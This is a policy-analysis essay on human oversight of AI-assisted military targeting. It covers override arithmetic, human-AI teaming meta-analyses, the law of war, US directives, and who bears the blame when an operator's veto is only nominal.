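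How much authority operators have is also a choice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate actions now. Operators would then no longer start an inquiry, which is the first part of initiative, and could only object. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice, not future systems.

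### When overrides help

Suppose a machine sorts 1,000 contacts into two classes and gets 900 right. An operator reviews every answer and overrides 60 per cent of the machine's errors. Whether the review improves decisions depends on how often the operator also overrides correct answers.

| | Overrides 8% of correct answers | Overrides 5% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors corrected | 60 | 60 |
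| Correct answers overturned | 72 | 45 |
| Final answers that are right | 888 | 915 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.2 points | +1.5 points |

The operator is equally good at catching mistakes in both columns. In general, if the machine's accuracy is a, and the operator overrides a share c of its errors and a share f of its correct answers, the change in accuracy is

c(1 − a) − f × a.

Here the operator's overrides leave accuracy unchanged when f is about 6.7 per cent. The test is simpler with two classes, where overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. Overrides are right 45 per cent of the time in the first column and 57 per cent in the second.

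The more accurate the machine, the fewer of its correct answers an operator can wrongly override before overriding does more harm than good. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the operator still catches 60 per cent of its errors, the break-even point falls to about 0.6 per cent of its correct answers. Sensible operators would override a better machine less often, but they can adjust only if they know how good it is. The kind of errors that remain also matters. An operator might easily spot a drone that the software has labelled an airliner, but could be no better than the software at telling apart two aircraft that look the same on radar.

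Overall accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that the ship engages every contact whose final label is "hostile", and that a wrongful engagement counts as 9 units of harm and a missed hostile as 1. If all the overrides in the first column change "hostile" to "not hostile", the operator prevents 60 wrongful engagements but misses 72 hostiles. This prevents 540 units of harm and adds 72, so the outcome is much better even though accuracy has fallen.

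If all the overrides in the second column went the other way, the operator would find 60 hostiles that the machine missed, avoiding a cost of 60, but would engage 45 contacts that are not hostile, adding a cost of 405. Accuracy would rise, but so would the total cost, by 345. Under the earlier threshold rule, the operator needs more than a 90 per cent chance that a contact is hostile to start an engagement, but only a 10 per cent chance that it is not hostile to stop one.

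This gives some support to a display that lets the operator stop engagements but not start them, unless missing a hostile is the worse error, as it may be when a missile is heading towards a crowded ship.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average assisted person would do better than roughly three-quarters of unassisted people. But people with an AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

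Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using a largely different and much larger set of experiments. The pattern was similar:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

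Only 171 of the results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone, so the last figure is based on fewer results. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

The 2024 paper supports the premise about interventions when people are better judges than the AI. In those cases, the combination of the two beat either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Since people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, they probably overrode too many correct AI answers, accepted too many wrong ones, or both. In tasks that, like classification, involve choosing among fixed options, the combination also did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

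These figures slightly understate the value of the combination, because they compare it with whichever of the two did better alone, and researchers learn which that was only after the experiment. A navy must choose in advance, and may not know whether its crews or its classifier will do better against a new enemy. The experiments also mostly compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, so they provide little evidence about how much initiative to give an operator who has one.

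Dividing the work looks more promising than having both people and the AI answer every question. In the 2024 data, only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was small (g = 0.22) and could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found significantly better results where people and the AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory and does not establish a cause. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers.

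Jamieson and Skraaning discuss another meta-analysis, by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which relates more directly to initiative because it compares more automation with less. It combined 18 experiments that each tested at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine does more of a given stage or takes over a later one, such as selecting an action. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one variable rises or falls with another.

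With more automation, routine performance tended to improve (0.51), but performance after the automation failed (−0.34) and people's awareness of the situation (−0.29) tended to get worse. Workload tended to fall (−0.24), but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information, which fits the experiments in which wrong commands did more damage than wrong status reports.

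Tau measures how consistent these patterns were, not the size of the gains and losses, so a designer cannot use it to weigh one against the other. Also, the main measure of failure was how well people did a task by hand after the automation broke down, but when an operator is looking at a wrong label, the system still seems to be working.

### How far the laboratory resembles combat

The participants in the 2024 meta-analysis included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from them may underestimate what a trained crew would gain. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, and therefore provides little direct evidence about systems like Patriot.

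Experimenters need many machine errors to measure how people respond to them. In the field, serious errors may be so rare that most operators never see one, which probably makes them slower to suspect one. An enemy may also be trying to cause an error, and the operator's superiors may be demanding an answer.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a partly automated system that located and identified the target but left weapon release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, and the paper recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. This suggests that having a decision to make helps people stay alert. But the system identified the target, so the result does not show that pilots would notice a wrong identification.

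Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers cannot deduce from experimental data how people will perform in the complex ones. They would prefer to build design principles from observation. That would give more weight to incidents such as the loss of Iran Air flight 655, but investigators study the cases in which a crew trusted a wrong label and seldom the many in which crews trusted a correct one. Nobody can therefore calculate from disasters alone how often overriding the machine would have been a mistake.

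### Human judgement as a requirement

Some people hold that a person must judge each use of force even if a machine would be more accurate. One reason is that a decision to kill should involve someone who understands what killing means, and another is that somebody must be answerable for it. This argument does not depend on the four premises, and a low rate of successful overrides does not refute it. But if the machine really were better and requiring a person's judgement led to more civilian deaths, supporters would have to explain to those at risk why the principle justified the additional deaths.

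The law of war gives a more practical reason. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. A related rule requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

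An officer cannot respond to doubt that the display leaves out, as when the example contact appears only as "hostile". But what counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and a check that takes a minute may not be feasible when a missile is ten seconds away.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The ICRC's 2021 position also called for a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision that allows people to intervene in time. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a 2022 report on the human-machine interfaces of autonomous weapons that treats interface design and training as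 part of human control. Both positions imply that a veto button is not enough if its user has no time or information.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also lists requirements for realistic testing and compliance with the law of war.

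That text dates from January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that, so a revised directive could change these requirements.

A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the 2023 directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It argues that people should stop talking about a human "in the loop", because people do not continuously oversee even existing conventional weapons. On this view, the judgement that matters is the one a person makes before releasing the weapon. This fits a missile that flies beyond radio contact. But a person judging at launch has only the information available then, so the longer a weapon searches for a target by itself, the less that judgement covers.

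The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only nominates targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter a great deal for approval queues, where the important judgements may be made before anyone operates a weapon.

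The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes two allied standards, a British commitment to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American wording, neither specifies how much time an operator must have or what the screen must show. Both can apply to very different weapons, but a commander can also cite them to defend a 20-second approval.

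A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives some idea of how such principles work in practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, since the military has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

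On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to give people real control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on human rights and humanitarian concerns. Their point is consistent with the experiments on suggested labels, in which people often approved wrong answers they were free to reject.

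### Who takes the blame

A person with nominal control may add little safety and still be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the automated system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 may have treated that officer this way, since the system's design and the crews' training contributed so much to the shootdown.

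A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". People do have to be responsible, because software cannot be held accountable. But the statement does not specify how much responsibility belongs to the operator, who may have seen one word on a screen, and how much belongs to the superiors who chose the display, the threshold and the number of targets per shift.

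The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 comes closer to addressing this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require designs that enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This would protect operators if "enable" means that they must have enough time and evidence to decide. But if the requirement is met whenever somebody presses a button, the bill would write the crumple zone into law, leaving operators to take the blame for decisions they had little chance to judge.

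The blame operators expect also affects how they use their initiative. Someone who expects punishment for a wrongful engagement but not for a missed attacker has a reason to veto too often, and someone who expects the reverse has a reason to approve everything. A record of what was on the screen, and for how long, would help investigators judge whether an operator had a fair chance to decide correctly. The first War on the Rocks commentary cites a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that nobody could do this for an AI system if no one can trace how it arrived at a target.

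Removing a useless veto would at least make it clear that whoever deployed the system is responsible. It would also remove any remaining chance that the operator would notice a problem, so it makes sense only where that chance is close to zero.

### When delay kills

The case for automation is strongest when waiting for a person's approval would lead to deaths. Suppose ten missiles are heading for a base, and the wait lets two more of them through, each killing 20 people. Suppose also that, without the approval step, the automatic system would mistakenly shoot down two friendly aircraft that an operator would have saved, each with two people aboard. Requiring approval would then result in 40 more deaths at the base while saving the four people in the aircraft.

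If one of the two aircraft is an airliner with 200 people aboard, requiring approval still loses 40 lives but saves 202. As with locked declarations, the case for letting the system fire by itself depends on keeping bystanders out of the area.

The War on the Rocks commentary calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI that makes targeting decisions, but says it works only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Software that nominates buildings for attack has no such range. A building usually poses no immediate threat, so the argument that delay is dangerous seldom applies.
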